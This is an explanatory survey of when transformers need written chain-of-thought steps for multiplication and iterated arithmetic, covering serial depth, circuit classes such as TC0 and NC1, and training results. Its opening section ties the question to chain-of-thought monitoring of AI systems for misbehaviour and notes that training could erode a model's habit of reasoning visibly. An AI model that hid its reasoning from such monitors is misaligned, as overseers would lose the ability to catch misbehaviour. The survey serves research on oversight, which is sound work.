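# Multi-digit multiplication and iterated arithmetic as tests of when language models need written steps

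## How a transformer multiplies, with and without written steps

Researchers use multi-digit multiplication and iterated arithmetic to test when a language model needs to write down intermediate steps. A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Most models multiply long numbers much more reliably when they can write out their working than when they must give the product at once. Researchers call this working, which the model writes before its answer and can then read back, a chain of thought (CoT). An answer with no steps before it is a direct answer, a condition that many papers label "no CoT".

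The gap between the two conditions has at least two possible explanations. The network may be unable to finish the calculation without written steps, or the steps may only be the easiest route given its training. The difference matters for overseeing AI systems. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that people can watch a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and that this works best on tasks the model cannot complete without thinking out loud. If a model only tends to think out loud, later training could remove the habit. Arithmetic is convenient for studying this question because every answer is easy to check and an experimenter can make a problem harder one digit or one operation at a time.

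### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or, in many arithmetic experiments, single digits. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then rewrites these vectors. Each layer begins with attention, which gives every position a weighted mix of information from that position and the ones before it. This lets the model combine digits from the two numbers being multiplied. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for every possible next token and picks one. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one output token. The model appends that token to the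 text and runs again.

The model processes all positions in parallel during a forward pass, so a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper. The fifth layer can use only what the fourth layer has computed at the same position or an earlier one. As He, Fan and colleagues (2026) put it in *Ceiling of a Task*, information in a model with L layers therefore travels at most L steps before an output token appears. A 12-layer model gets 12 rounds of computation for both two-digit and 200-digit numbers.

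Models store the vectors of earlier positions and reuse them in later passes, which saves computation but does not lift the limit. When the model processes a new token, its fifth layer can look up stored results from the fourth layer at earlier positions, but not from the twelfth. As Korbak and colleagues point out, information can pass from late layers back to early ones only through the text. The model therefore has to write a result from its last layer as a token before its first layer can use it. The model reads each written token in a new pass, where that result is available from the first layer, so a chain of T tokens gives T passes in sequence.

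Counting layers is a rough way to measure this limit, since it is unclear what should count as a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, break the network down into elementary operations on at most two numbers and count the operations along the longest path. They are after its serial depth: the smallest number of steps that must follow one another, however much work the network does side by side. Adding up n numbers, for instance, takes about log₂ n rounds, because the network can add them in pairs, then add the pairs, and so on. For Google's Gemma 3 models they obtain upper bounds from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

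depth ≈ L × (4·⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here d is the length of the vectors and S is the number of tokens in the input. A model with 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and an input of 131,072 tokens has 82 steps per layer and 2,624 in all. Doubling the input adds one step per layer, so a longer problem adds almost no depth.

Sheffield and colleagues find that, in models with published weights, this depth closely follows the layer count and has grown slowly in recent years. Some designs avoid this limit through repetition. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, and a latent-reasoning model feeds a vector back to its first layer in place of a token. Either way, the depth of one run is multiplied by the number of repetitions. It is not publicly known how much OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra relies on such repetition, though some reporting suggests a looped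 design. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues consider this compatible with a two- or threefold increase over OpenAI's previous models.

### Long multiplication as column sums

Take two four-digit numbers and number their digits from the right, so that a_0 and b_0 are the ones digits. A partial product is the product of one digit of the first number and one digit of the second. The partial product a_i·b_j belongs in column i + j of the answer, because the two digits stand for multiples of 10^i and 10^j. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the procedure as follows, with r_k for the carry out of column k and no carry into column 0:

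- Column sum: s_k = the sum of a_i·b_j over all i + j = k
- Running column sum: s_k + r_(k−1)
- Digit: the remainder when the running column sum is divided by 10
- Carry: the whole-number quotient of the same division

For 8331 × 5015 the calculation runs like this, from the ones column upward:

| Column | Partial products | Column sum | Carry in | Running column sum | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
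| 0 | 1·5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1·1 + 3·5 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1·0 + 3·1 + 3·5 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 1·5 + 3·0 + 3·1 + 8·5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 3·5 + 3·0 + 8·1 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 3·5 + 8·0 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 8·5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The digits, read from the bottom row up, give 41,779,965.

The 16 partial products do not depend on one another, so a network could compute them all at once. But carries link the columns, so the digit in column k depends on every partial product with i + j ≤ k, as Bai and colleagues stress. For column 3, that is ten of the 16. Carries also get larger than in the addition of two numbers, where they never exceed 1. In 9999 × 9999, the carry into column 4 is 35. At each stage, the running column sum is enough to determine both the digit to write and the carry to pass on.

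### The same product as a written chain

A model with room to write usually follows the layout that schools teach, one row for each digit of the second number. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, illustrate it with 12 × 34, which becomes 48 + 360 and then 408. For 8331 × 5015 the rows and running totals are:

- 8331 × 5 = 41,655
- 8331 × 10 = 83,310, which brings the total to 124,965
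- 8331 × 0 = 0 in the hundreds row, which leaves the total at 124,965
- 8331 × 5,000 = 41,655,000, which brings the total to 41,779,965

Bai and colleagues train on chains of this kind with every number reversed and padded with zeros. The appendix to their paper uses this same product as its example, though it prints the first and last rows one digit short. With the missing digits restored, the chain is:

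`55614 + 013380 (569421) + 0000000 (5694210) + 00055614`

The brackets hold the running totals, and the answer, `56997714`, follows. No single part of the chain is hard, because the model only multiplies a four-digit number by one digit or adds two numbers, and it can read earlier results from the text. But writing the steps makes the output longer. If each digit, plus sign and bracket is one token, the chain has 46 tokens, which is the median Deng and colleagues report for four-digit problems. The median for nine-digit problems is 246.

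### Why many experiments put the lowest digit first

Carries move from right to left, so a model that writes the product in the usual order, highest digit first, has to work out all the carries before it writes anything. The first digit of the product can depend on the last digit of a factor. For example, 3,333 × 3 is 9,999, but 3,334 × 3 is 10,002.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, state the point formally for addition. An algorithm that outputs a sum from the highest digit down needs all digits of both numbers from the start, while one that works from the lowest digit up needs only the two digits at each position and the carry. They trained a transformer of about 10.6 million parameters on three-digit addition with the answers written in each order. With the usual order, accuracy levelled off slightly above 85 percent even with 10,000 training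 examples. With the answer reversed, the model went from failure to perfect addition somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples.

Writing the lowest digit first only partly simplifies multiplication. The carries come in a convenient order, but the middle columns still depend on many digit pairs at once. Even so, according to *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation* (2025), Shen and colleagues showed that transformers that write products this way can generalise to longer integers. The reversed order does not make a model learn the digits in the order a pupil would. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), small transformers that learned to add four numbers mastered the higher digits before the lower ones, even when they had to write the lowest digit first.

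### Answer digits as a limited scratchpad

A transformer that answers directly, without written steps, still runs one forward pass for each token of the answer. If each digit is a token, an eight-digit product takes eight passes, and each pass after the first can read the digits already written. The answer therefore also serves as a scratchpad, but a poor one, because each digit records only the remainder when a running column sum is divided by ten, not the carry.

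In the worked example, columns 2 and 3 both produce the digit 9, but column 2 passes on a carry of 1 and column 3 a carry of 4. Columns 4 and 5 both produce a 7, with carries of 2 and 1. A model therefore cannot determine the carry from the written digit alone. It has to recompute the carry from the original numbers or retrieve it from the stored vectors of earlier positions, where only higher layers can reach it. In small transformers that multiply directly, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, found the carry in the vector at the position from which the model predicts the digit.

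The written digits make the carry easier to recover. Suppose a model is about to fill column 4 and needs the carry out of column 3. The partial products in column 3 add up to 48 and the written digit is 9, so the carry into column 3 must have been 1, 11, 21 or another number ending in 1. The partial products in column 2 add up to only 18, too little to produce a carry of 11, so the carry in was 1. Column 3 therefore totals 49, and the carry out is 4. A model that can see the written digit needs only a rough estimate of the earlier carry to find the next one exactly.

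### Iterated arithmetic

Iterated arithmetic applies many operations in succession, each taking the previous result as its input. For example, ((2 + 3) × 4 − 6) × 2 gives 5, then 20, then 14, then 28. A chain of thought for this problem is the list of intermediate values. A direct answer has only two digits, so it offers almost no room to store those values. Long multiplication, by contrast, involves many small products that can be computed in parallel, and its answer gets longer as the input does.

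A calculation's serial depth can be smaller than its number of operations. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but a network can add them in pairs and finish in three rounds. To find problems with no shortcut to a fixed depth, researchers use more abstract operations. A study by He and colleagues uses long products of elements of a group, which is a set of reversible moves such as reorderings of five objects. A model that writes out its steps can solve the problem by recording the running product after each move.

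### Three questions about the need for steps

Whether any transformer of fixed depth can do a task is a mathematical question. He et al. call the best accuracy such a model can reach the task's "ceiling", which doesn't depend on how the model was trained. The ceiling applies to problems that keep growing while the model's depth stays the same. For numbers of one fixed length, a large enough network could in principle store every answer, although there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers.

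Even when a solution exists, experiments are needed to show whether training will find it. Deng and colleagues observe that written steps show the model how to reach the answer during training and serve as a scratchpad when it answers. A model that fails without steps may have lacked the instruction rather than the scratchpad. Bai and colleagues found that a two-layer network learned to multiply four-digit numbers directly under one training method but almost never got them right under ordinary training. Its failure under ordinary training is therefore weak evidence of what it could do.

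The final question is whether a given model, as people use it, needs the steps it writes. It may write them for a problem it could answer directly, or it may depend on them for a problem that another model of the same size solves without them. Only tests on the model itself, such as forbidding or erasing the steps, can decide this. If no fixed-depth transformer can do a task without written steps, training cannot find a way, and every such model needs the steps once the problems are long enough. If a solution does exist, training may still not find it, and a given model may still need the steps.

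### Early evidence from scratchpads

In 2021 large language models could write programs but struggled to execute them. Given a handful of examples, GPT-3 had trouble adding numbers of more than three digits. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed part of the problem to making the model do everything in one forward pass, with the same fixed amount of computation for easy and hard problems. They kept the architecture but let the model write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before its answer. The scratchpad for 29 + 57 includes the carries, which a direct answer omits. It records 9 + 7 as a 6 with a carry of 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 as an 8 with a carry of 0, and ends with 86.

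One study fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 additions of numbers with up to eight digits, with and without a scratchpad for writing out intermediate steps. Above a certain size, the models with a scratchpad solved the task, while those without one failed even at the largest size tested. On numbers of nine and ten digits, longer than any in training, the models with a scratchpad improved steadily with size, while those without one failed completely.

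Scratchpads also helped with other calculations. On polynomials of degree three or less, a fine-tuned model of 8 billion parameters rose from 31.8 to 50.7 percent correct. On short synthetic Python programs, a model of about 137 billion parameters rose from 20 to 41.5 percent when it wrote down the value of every variable after each line. Programs written by people were harder, and with only 374 training tasks, direct prediction got 10.3 percent of tasks right while the scratchpad got 5.1. The scratchpad did better than direct prediction once Nye and colleagues added many more example programs, and it reached 26.6 percent with their largest mix of data. A model evidently has to learn how to use a scratchpad before it helps. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that scratchpads grow with the computation and can become hard to use reliably over long sequences.

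These comparisons mix the two jobs of written steps, since a model trained on scratchpads also sees more information in each training example. To control for this on addition, Nye and colleagues took a model that had already learned to use the scratchpad and trained it further to answer directly. It did not do significantly better than a model that had never seen a scratchpad, so the extra information in training did not seem to explain the gain on its own. But the control tried only an abrupt switch from full steps to none, so it didn't test whether a model could keep the skill if the steps were removed gradually.

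## What circuit theory says about multiplication and iterated arithmetic

Researchers study what a transformer of fixed depth can never compute by comparing its forward pass with a Boolean circuit, a network of gates through which bits flow only from input to output. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips a single bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth, the circuit counterpart of serial depth, is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

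One circuit handles inputs of one length only, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. Complexity theorists classify problems by how these circuits must grow with n. Three classes matter for arithmetic, and all of them limit the size to a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³:

- AC0: the depth stays fixed, and AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs.
- TC0: the same, but with majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.
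- NC1: each gate takes at most two inputs, and the depth can grow in proportion to log n.

AC0 lies inside TC0, TC0 inside NC1, and NC1 inside P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, because no AC0 circuit can compute the majority of its input bits. Whether TC0 is strictly smaller than NC1 is an open question, and much of the theory of chain of thought depends on it.

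### One forward pass as a threshold circuit

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove that TC0 circuits can simulate a transformer's forward pass. Their main assumption is logarithmic precision, meaning that for an input of n tokens, the vector at each position holds a number of bits proportional to log n. A vector of that size can record the positions of a few other tokens but can't hold the whole input.

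The proof relies on lookup tables. A function of 2·log₂ n bits has only n² possible inputs, so a circuit can assign one AND gate to each of them and collect the results with OR gates. For 1,024 tokens, that takes about a million AND gates. Any operation on a few of these short values therefore has a circuit of depth 3, however complicated the operation is. Attention also has to add up information from all n positions, which majority gates can do at some fixed depth D. The circuit for one transformer layer has five stages:

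1. Look up the attention score for every pair of positions, all in parallel (depth 3).
2. Add up the scores at each position (depth D).
3. Use this total to work out how much each position contributes (depth 3).
4. Add up the contributions (depth D).
5. Look up the output of the feed-forward network (depth 3).

The initial vectors take another three levels of gates, so a transformer with L layers has a circuit of depth 3 + L × (9 + 2D). The input length n does not appear in this formula.

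This bound applies to a single pass, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that it doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output. He et al. extend it to any fixed number of passes, and they base their idea of a task's ceiling on this extension. But a direct answer to a long multiplication takes one pass per digit, so the bound limits each pass but not the whole answer. A short answer to an iterated arithmetic problem takes only a few passes, so the extended bound still limits it.

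### How a fixed-depth circuit multiplies

Multiplying two numbers and adding up many numbers are both in TC0. Ashok Chandra, Larry Stockmeyer and Uzi Vishkin showed in 1984 that both tasks are about as hard as taking a majority vote, in the sense that a fixed-depth circuit for any one of the three can be turned into a fixed-depth circuit for the others.

In binary, a partial product is 1 only if both bits are 1, so n² AND gates can compute all the partial products of two n-bit numbers at once. The harder part is adding them up without passing carries from column to column. A circuit can do this by adding each column separately and leaving the carries until the end. In 8331 × 5015, the column sums are 5, 16, 18, 48, 23, 15 and 40, starting from the ones column. None has more than two digits, so the sums of every other column fit side by side in one number:

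- Columns 0, 2, 4 and 6 give 40 | 23 | 18 | 05, or 40,231,805.
- Columns 1, 3 and 5 give 15 | 48 | 16, with a zero at the end, or 1,548,160.

These two numbers add up to 41,779,965, the correct product. The multiplication has become a single addition.

With longer numbers, a column sum can extend into more than one neighbouring column, so the circuit groups the columns into blocks about log₂ n bits wide. The total for each block fits within two blocks, so the totals of alternate blocks again fit side by side. Each total is also small enough for the circuit to test every possible value in parallel, using majority gates to check whether the total is at least 1, at least 2 and so on.

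The final addition may still involve carries, but the circuit can find them all at once. In decimal, a carry enters a column exactly when the digits in some lower column add to 10 or more and the digits in every column between them add to 9 or more. AND and OR gates can check this for all pairs of columns in parallel.

Multiplying many numbers together is also in TC0, as William Hesse, Eric Allender and David Barrington proved in 2002, even though it looks more serial because each product feeds into the next. The method turns multiplication into addition. Modulo a small prime, every nonzero remainder is a power of one particular number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2, 6 and 5, the circuit adds their exponents, 2, 3 and 5, to get 10. The powers repeat every six steps, so the tenth power equals the fourth, which is 4. This is the remainder when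 the product, 60, is divided by 7. The circuit does this for many small primes at once and reconstructs the full product from the remainders.

None of this guarantees that a transformer can multiply, since a forward pass might be weaker than TC0. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that for every problem in TC0, there is a transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision that solves it directly, provided that its vectors can grow polynomially with the input length and its weights can differ for each input length. Fixed depth alone therefore does not prevent a transformer from multiplying without written steps, although a particular model may be too narrow or its training may not find the right weights.

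### Tasks that seem to need more depth

Computing a long product of reorderings of five objects, which form the group S5, may be beyond TC0 circuits. Barrington proved in the late 1980s that finding the final order is NC1-complete, which means that a fixed-depth circuit can convert any problem in NC1 into a product of this kind. If TC0 circuits could compute these products, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

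Barrington's proof represents "true" by a certain way of cycling the five objects and "false" by leaving them in place. To compute "a and b", one applies the moves for a, then the moves for b, then undoes a, then undoes b. If either is false, the moves cancel out. If both are true and the cycles are well chosen, the result is another cycle, which again stands for "true". Each level of the original circuit makes the sequence about four times longer, so a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a product of polynomial length.

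This trick fails when the order of operations does not matter, as with integer multiplication, because the moves then always cancel. It also fails in any solvable group, where repeating the construction eventually leaves only "false". The reorderings of four objects form a solvable group, but those of five do not.

Ordinary arithmetic can be just as hard when it is nested. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) study expressions such as (2 + 3) × (4 − 1), evaluated modulo a prime. The difficulty comes from the nesting rather than the size of the numbers, since every intermediate value modulo 7, for example, is a single digit. Nested expressions can encode logic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then x × y means "x and y" and 1 − x means "not x". Evaluating these expressions is therefore at least as hard as any problem in NC1. Feng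 and colleagues conclude that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, every transformer of fixed depth, logarithmic precision and polynomial width fails on some expressions once they are long enough. They prove the same for solving systems of linear equations modulo a prime.

NC1 problems are still highly parallel. A network can combine reorderings in pairs, just as it can add numbers in pairs, so it can combine a sequence of 1,024 reorderings in ten rounds.

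Repeated squaring seems to require far more depth. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed it in 1996 as a way to lock information for a set amount of time, however many computers an opponent has. The task is to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by N, the product of two secret primes. Starting from 2 with N = 77, the first five results are 4, 16, 25, 9 and 4. Leaving the division until the end is impractical because each squaring doubles the length of the number. After 30 squarings, a 1,000-bit number would have about a trillion bits.

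Anyone who knows the prime factors can take a shortcut. Because 77 is 7 × 11, the powers of 2 repeat every 60 steps. Ten squarings give 2^1,024, which has the same remainder as 2^4, or 16. Without the factors, no known method is much faster than doing the squarings one after another. Li and colleagues test repeated squaring but use prime moduli below 1,000, and they acknowledge that their version does not exactly meet the conditions of the hardness assumption.

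### What is proved and what is assumed

| Task | Place | Is it outside TC0? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up many numbers | TC0 | No |
| Multiplying two numbers | TC0, but not AC0 | No |
| Multiplying many numbers | TC0, but not AC0 | No |
| Long sequences of reorderings of five objects | NC1-complete | Yes, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Nested expressions modulo a prime | At least as hard as NC1 | Yes, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
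| Repeated squaring modulo a composite number | P, if the input has one token per squaring | Yes, if there is no fast parallel method |

The positive results in this table are theorems, while the claims that a task lies outside TC0 all rest on assumptions. Most researchers believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but a proof seemed far off in early 2026. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) improved a ten-year-old record for how many gates certain problems need, but only for circuits with two layers of threshold gates. In slides from April, Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) describe a separation that looks much easier to prove as a "Big Open Problem": whether TC0 fails to contain NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions may take exponential time even to check. In August, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) still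 listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question. A proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would have answered it, since NC1 lies inside P.

AI systems then solved several major problems in complexity theory within weeks. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different. But as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, this result concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers, so it does not separate TC0 from NC1. The breakthroughs that Aaronson (2026) describes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, published on November 25, do not include a result on TC0 and NC1 either.

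Two results from the same weeks are reasons for caution about unproved assumptions. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that OpenAI's models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Many theorems had assumed this hypothesis, which holds that certain logic problems need exponential time. OpenAI also proved that the exponent governing the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices is 9/4, although Aaronson recalls that colleagues were extremely confident it was 2. If the unproved assumption that TC0 differs from NC1 also turned out to be false, reorderings and nested expressions would no longer be examples of tasks that need written steps.

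### How precision changes the answer

The TC0 bound assumes that a model's numbers gain bits as the input gets longer. Li and colleagues prove that if a transformer's numbers instead have a constant number of bits and it rounds after every operation, one forward pass falls in AC0, even if the vectors grow polynomially with the input. On long enough inputs, such a model can no longer count. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, for example, a running total that grows by 1 at a time gets stuck at 2,048, because the format cannot represent 2,049.

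A circuit that can multiply can also count the ones in a string. For example, 1011 × 1111 is 1,123,221, and the middle digit, 3, is the number of ones in 1011. The same method works for strings of any length if enough zeros are placed between the digits to leave room for carries. AC0 circuits cannot count the ones in arbitrarily long strings, so they cannot multiply either. Because AC0 circuits can simulate any fixed-depth transformer with constant precision, no such transformer can compute the middle digit of every long product in one pass. This result does not depend on any unproved assumption.

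Real models roughly fit both the constant-precision and logarithmic-precision views. They use a fixed number of bits for each number, usually 16 or 32, which matches the constant-precision view. But for an input of 131,072 tokens, log₂ n is 17, so 16 bits is also about the length needed under the logarithmic view. The two views differ in what they imply for inputs that keep growing, and a real model has a maximum input length, so neither view is enough to determine whether a given model can multiply 20-digit numbers.

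The details of rounding matter too. Li and colleagues prove the TC0 bound for logarithmic precision with rounding after every addition, but only for fixed-point numbers. They leave open the case of floating-point numbers, which real models use. *Let Me Think!* (2025) instead uses a theorem by David Chiang that TC0 circuits can approximate any fixed-depth transformer with standard attention to within an exponentially small error. Infinitely precise numbers would make transformers much more powerful, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that researchers widely consider this unrealistic.

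### What written steps add

Li and colleagues prove that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T steps can simulate any circuit with T gates. Each written token is the output of one gate. The model's position encoding, which marks each token's place in the text, also specifies the type of the next gate and where to find its two inputs. Attention retrieves those inputs, the feed-forward network applies the gate, and the model writes the result as a token. Later passes can read that token, so the transformer's fixed depth doesn't limit the depth of the circuit it can simulate. This works even at constant precision, with vectors that grow only in proportion to log n. Low-precision models that cannot multiply in one pass can therefore do so with enough written steps.

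The number of steps matters:

- With about log n steps, a transformer gains nothing in these terms. The number of possible chains is only polynomial in n, so a fixed-depth circuit can try all of them in parallel and pick the one that the model would have written.
- With about n steps, it can record the running product of n reorderings.
- With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve every problem in P, as Merrill and Sabharwal prove in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). Their proof uses a simplified form of attention that averages over the best-matching positions.

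Feng and colleagues construct a transformer with five layers and five attention heads per layer that evaluates nested expressions modulo a prime. At each written step, it carries out one operation and copies the rest of the expression, so (2 + 3) × (4 − 1) modulo 7 becomes 5 × (4 − 1), then 5 × 3, then 1. The length of its vectors does not depend on the length of the expression. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width could evaluate all such expressions without written steps.

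### An unconditional limit, and where it applies

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, gave the first proof of a limit on multi-layer transformers that does not rely on an unproved conjecture. Their task is a chain of lookups. The prompt contains L tables, and the result from one table determines where to look in the next. The tables appear in reverse order, so the last one needed comes first in the prompt. Each position can draw information only from earlier positions, so the model's computation at a table's positions cannot depend on the lookups that lead to that table.

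Let H be the number of attention heads per layer, d the length of the vector each head handles and p the number of bits per number. Their product, H × d × p, measures how much information one position can receive in one layer. Chen, Peng and Wu prove that a transformer with L layers cannot solve the task for a prompt of n tokens whenever

H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

The proof works by showing that a narrow model with L layers gathers too little information to distinguish some sets of tables that require different answers. With one more layer, even a small model could solve the task. A single layer can also solve it by writing down the result of each lookup, so chain of thought has a proven advantage on this task.

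Chen, Peng and Wu suggest that their result helps explain why language models struggle with tasks such as multi-digit multiplication, but their theorem does not cover multiplication. The task it does cover is in TC0 for any fixed number of tables, since a transformer with one more layer can solve it. Unlike the TC0 bound, the result shows that a model can be one layer too shallow to solve a problem that is solvable at a fixed depth.

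The theorem also applies only to extraordinarily long prompts, as Kurtulush (2026) calculates in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*. Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, has 28 layers and 28 heads of length 128, and uses 16-bit numbers. H × d × p is therefore 57,344. Solving the inequality for n gives

n ≥ 57,344^(2^112) ≈ 10^(10^34.4)

This is a 1 followed by about 2.5 × 10^34 zeros. For the 64-layer model Qwen-2.5-32B, the threshold rises to about 10^(10^77.8). Even a tiny two-layer transformer, with 2,048 in place of 57,344, would need a prompt of about 10^848 tokens to reach it.

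Yet in Kurtulush's tests of three open models, written steps raised accuracy on two sets of ordinary-length mathematics problems by 54 to 68 percentage points. The theorem cannot explain those gains. Complexity classes describe problems that can grow without limit, while the problems in GSM8K, one of the two sets, take between two and eight steps. Kurtulush treats the theorem as motivation for the experiments and calls the assignment of benchmarks to complexity classes heuristic.

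The same caution applies to arithmetic. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their limits hold only for sufficiently large inputs and do not rule out success on small ones. A four-digit number fits in 14 bits, so a depth-3 circuit with at most 2^28 (about 268 million) AND gates could look up the product of any two four-digit numbers.

The assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ also does not explain why a large model might fail on a sequence of 50 reorderings. If each layer could combine neighbouring results in pairs, six layers would be enough for 50 reorderings, and 28 layers could handle more than 200 million.

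The constructions for multiplication are more informative at realistic lengths, because they describe circuits that work for numbers of any size. A table of answers for two 20-digit numbers would need about 8 × 10^39 entries, far more than any model could store. The column method needs only 400 partial products and a fixed number of rounds of addition. A model that reliably multiplies numbers of that length without written steps must therefore have learned a method of calculation.

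## Training models to multiply without written steps

A transformer can in principle multiply long numbers directly, if training finds the right weights. The simplest test is to train a model on questions and answers alone, such as 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, and then ask it for products it has not seen. Researchers who have done this report accuracies from 1 to 100 percent on four-digit numbers. The choice of training problems seems to explain more of that range than model size does.

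### Accuracy after training on answers alone

In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) used three sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model already trained on general text. They fine-tuned (further trained) each one on 808,000 random multiplication problems of a given length. The training examples for one version included only the answers, while those for another also included the partial products and running totals. The test problems did not appear in the training data.

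| Model | Layers | 4×4 digits, direct | 5×5 digits, direct | 4×4 digits, with steps | 5×5 digits, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 29% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 76% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 34% | 1% | 100% | 99% |

In their 2024 paper, Deng and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on multiplying seven-digit and nine-digit numbers. At both lengths, it scored 0 percent when it answered directly and 100 percent when it wrote out the steps.

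Bai and colleagues started from random weights and used a tenth of the data, 80,800 four-digit problems. Their two-layer model got about 1 percent of whole answers right, but about 81 percent of the individual digits in the eight-digit answers. The digit score was the same after 60 passes through the data. The model did no better on its own training problems, so it had not memorised them. A 12-layer model also got about 1 percent of answers and 80 percent of digits right.

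*GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* (2023) introduced MathGLM, a family of models that achieved far better results with far more training data. Its developers trained the models from scratch on 50 million arithmetic records, first with numbers of up to five digits and later with some of up to 12. Each record works through a long expression one operation at a time. For example, one turns 1912 × 6800 × 6022 − 7250 − 1624 into 13,001,600 × 6022 − 7250 − 1624 and continues from there. MathGLM therefore writes steps between operations but produces each product at once, so it answers a single multiplication without written steps.

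| MathGLM parameters | Layers | 3×3 digits | 4×4 digits | 5×5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 15 | 77.8% | 79.7% | 41.6% |
| 100 million | 35 | 91.4% | 80.4% | 55.6% |
| 500 million | 40 | 93.7% | 90.0% | 59.6% |
| 2 billion | 40 | 98.3% | 94.9% | 89.9% |

Writing out the steps between operations still mattered a great deal. On expressions that mix several operations, the largest model in this table scored 93.0 percent with those steps and 40.8 percent without them.

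The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Math is hard*, called this the right test but thought the results were closer to a refutation of the paper's title. He wrote that a 70 percent success rate would be great for free throws in basketball, but that there is no partial credit for coming close in multiplication. This is a fair point about reliability, since even the 2-billion-parameter model gets one in ten five-digit products wrong. But the training data can have included only a small share of the 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, so a model that gets 90 percent right must have learned something that works on new numbers.

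### Which digits a model learns first

Bai and colleagues also tracked the loss for each digit of the product. The loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct digit a lower probability, and training consists of reducing it. With the lowest digit written first, the digits fell into a clear order:

| Column of the product | Partial products in this column | Partial products in this and all lower columns | Learned in direct training? |
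|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ones) | 1 | 1 | Early |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Early |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | Later |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | No |
| 4 | 3 | 13 | No |
| 5 | 2 | 15 | No |
| 6 | 1 | 16 | No |
| 7 (highest) | 0 | 16 | Early |

The number of partial products behind each digit explains the results for the low columns well. The model learned the digits that depend on one, three and six partial products, in roughly that order, and failed once a digit depended on ten. It also learned the highest digit. That digit strictly depends on all 16 partial products, but the leading digits of the two factors nearly determine it. For example, any product of a four-digit number starting with 8 and one starting with 5 lies between 40 and 54 million, so its first digit is 4 or 5.

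In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) measured such shortcuts by calculating how much knowing certain digits of the factors reduces the uncertainty about one digit of the product. The last digits of the two factors remove all the uncertainty about the last digit of the product, and the first digits remove 79 percent of the uncertainty about its first digit. But the last digits remove only about 10 percent of the uncertainty about the product's second-to-last digit, and the first digits remove only about 9 percent for its second digit. Dziri and colleagues found that language models learned these patterns and often got the outer digits right even when the product as a whole was wrong.

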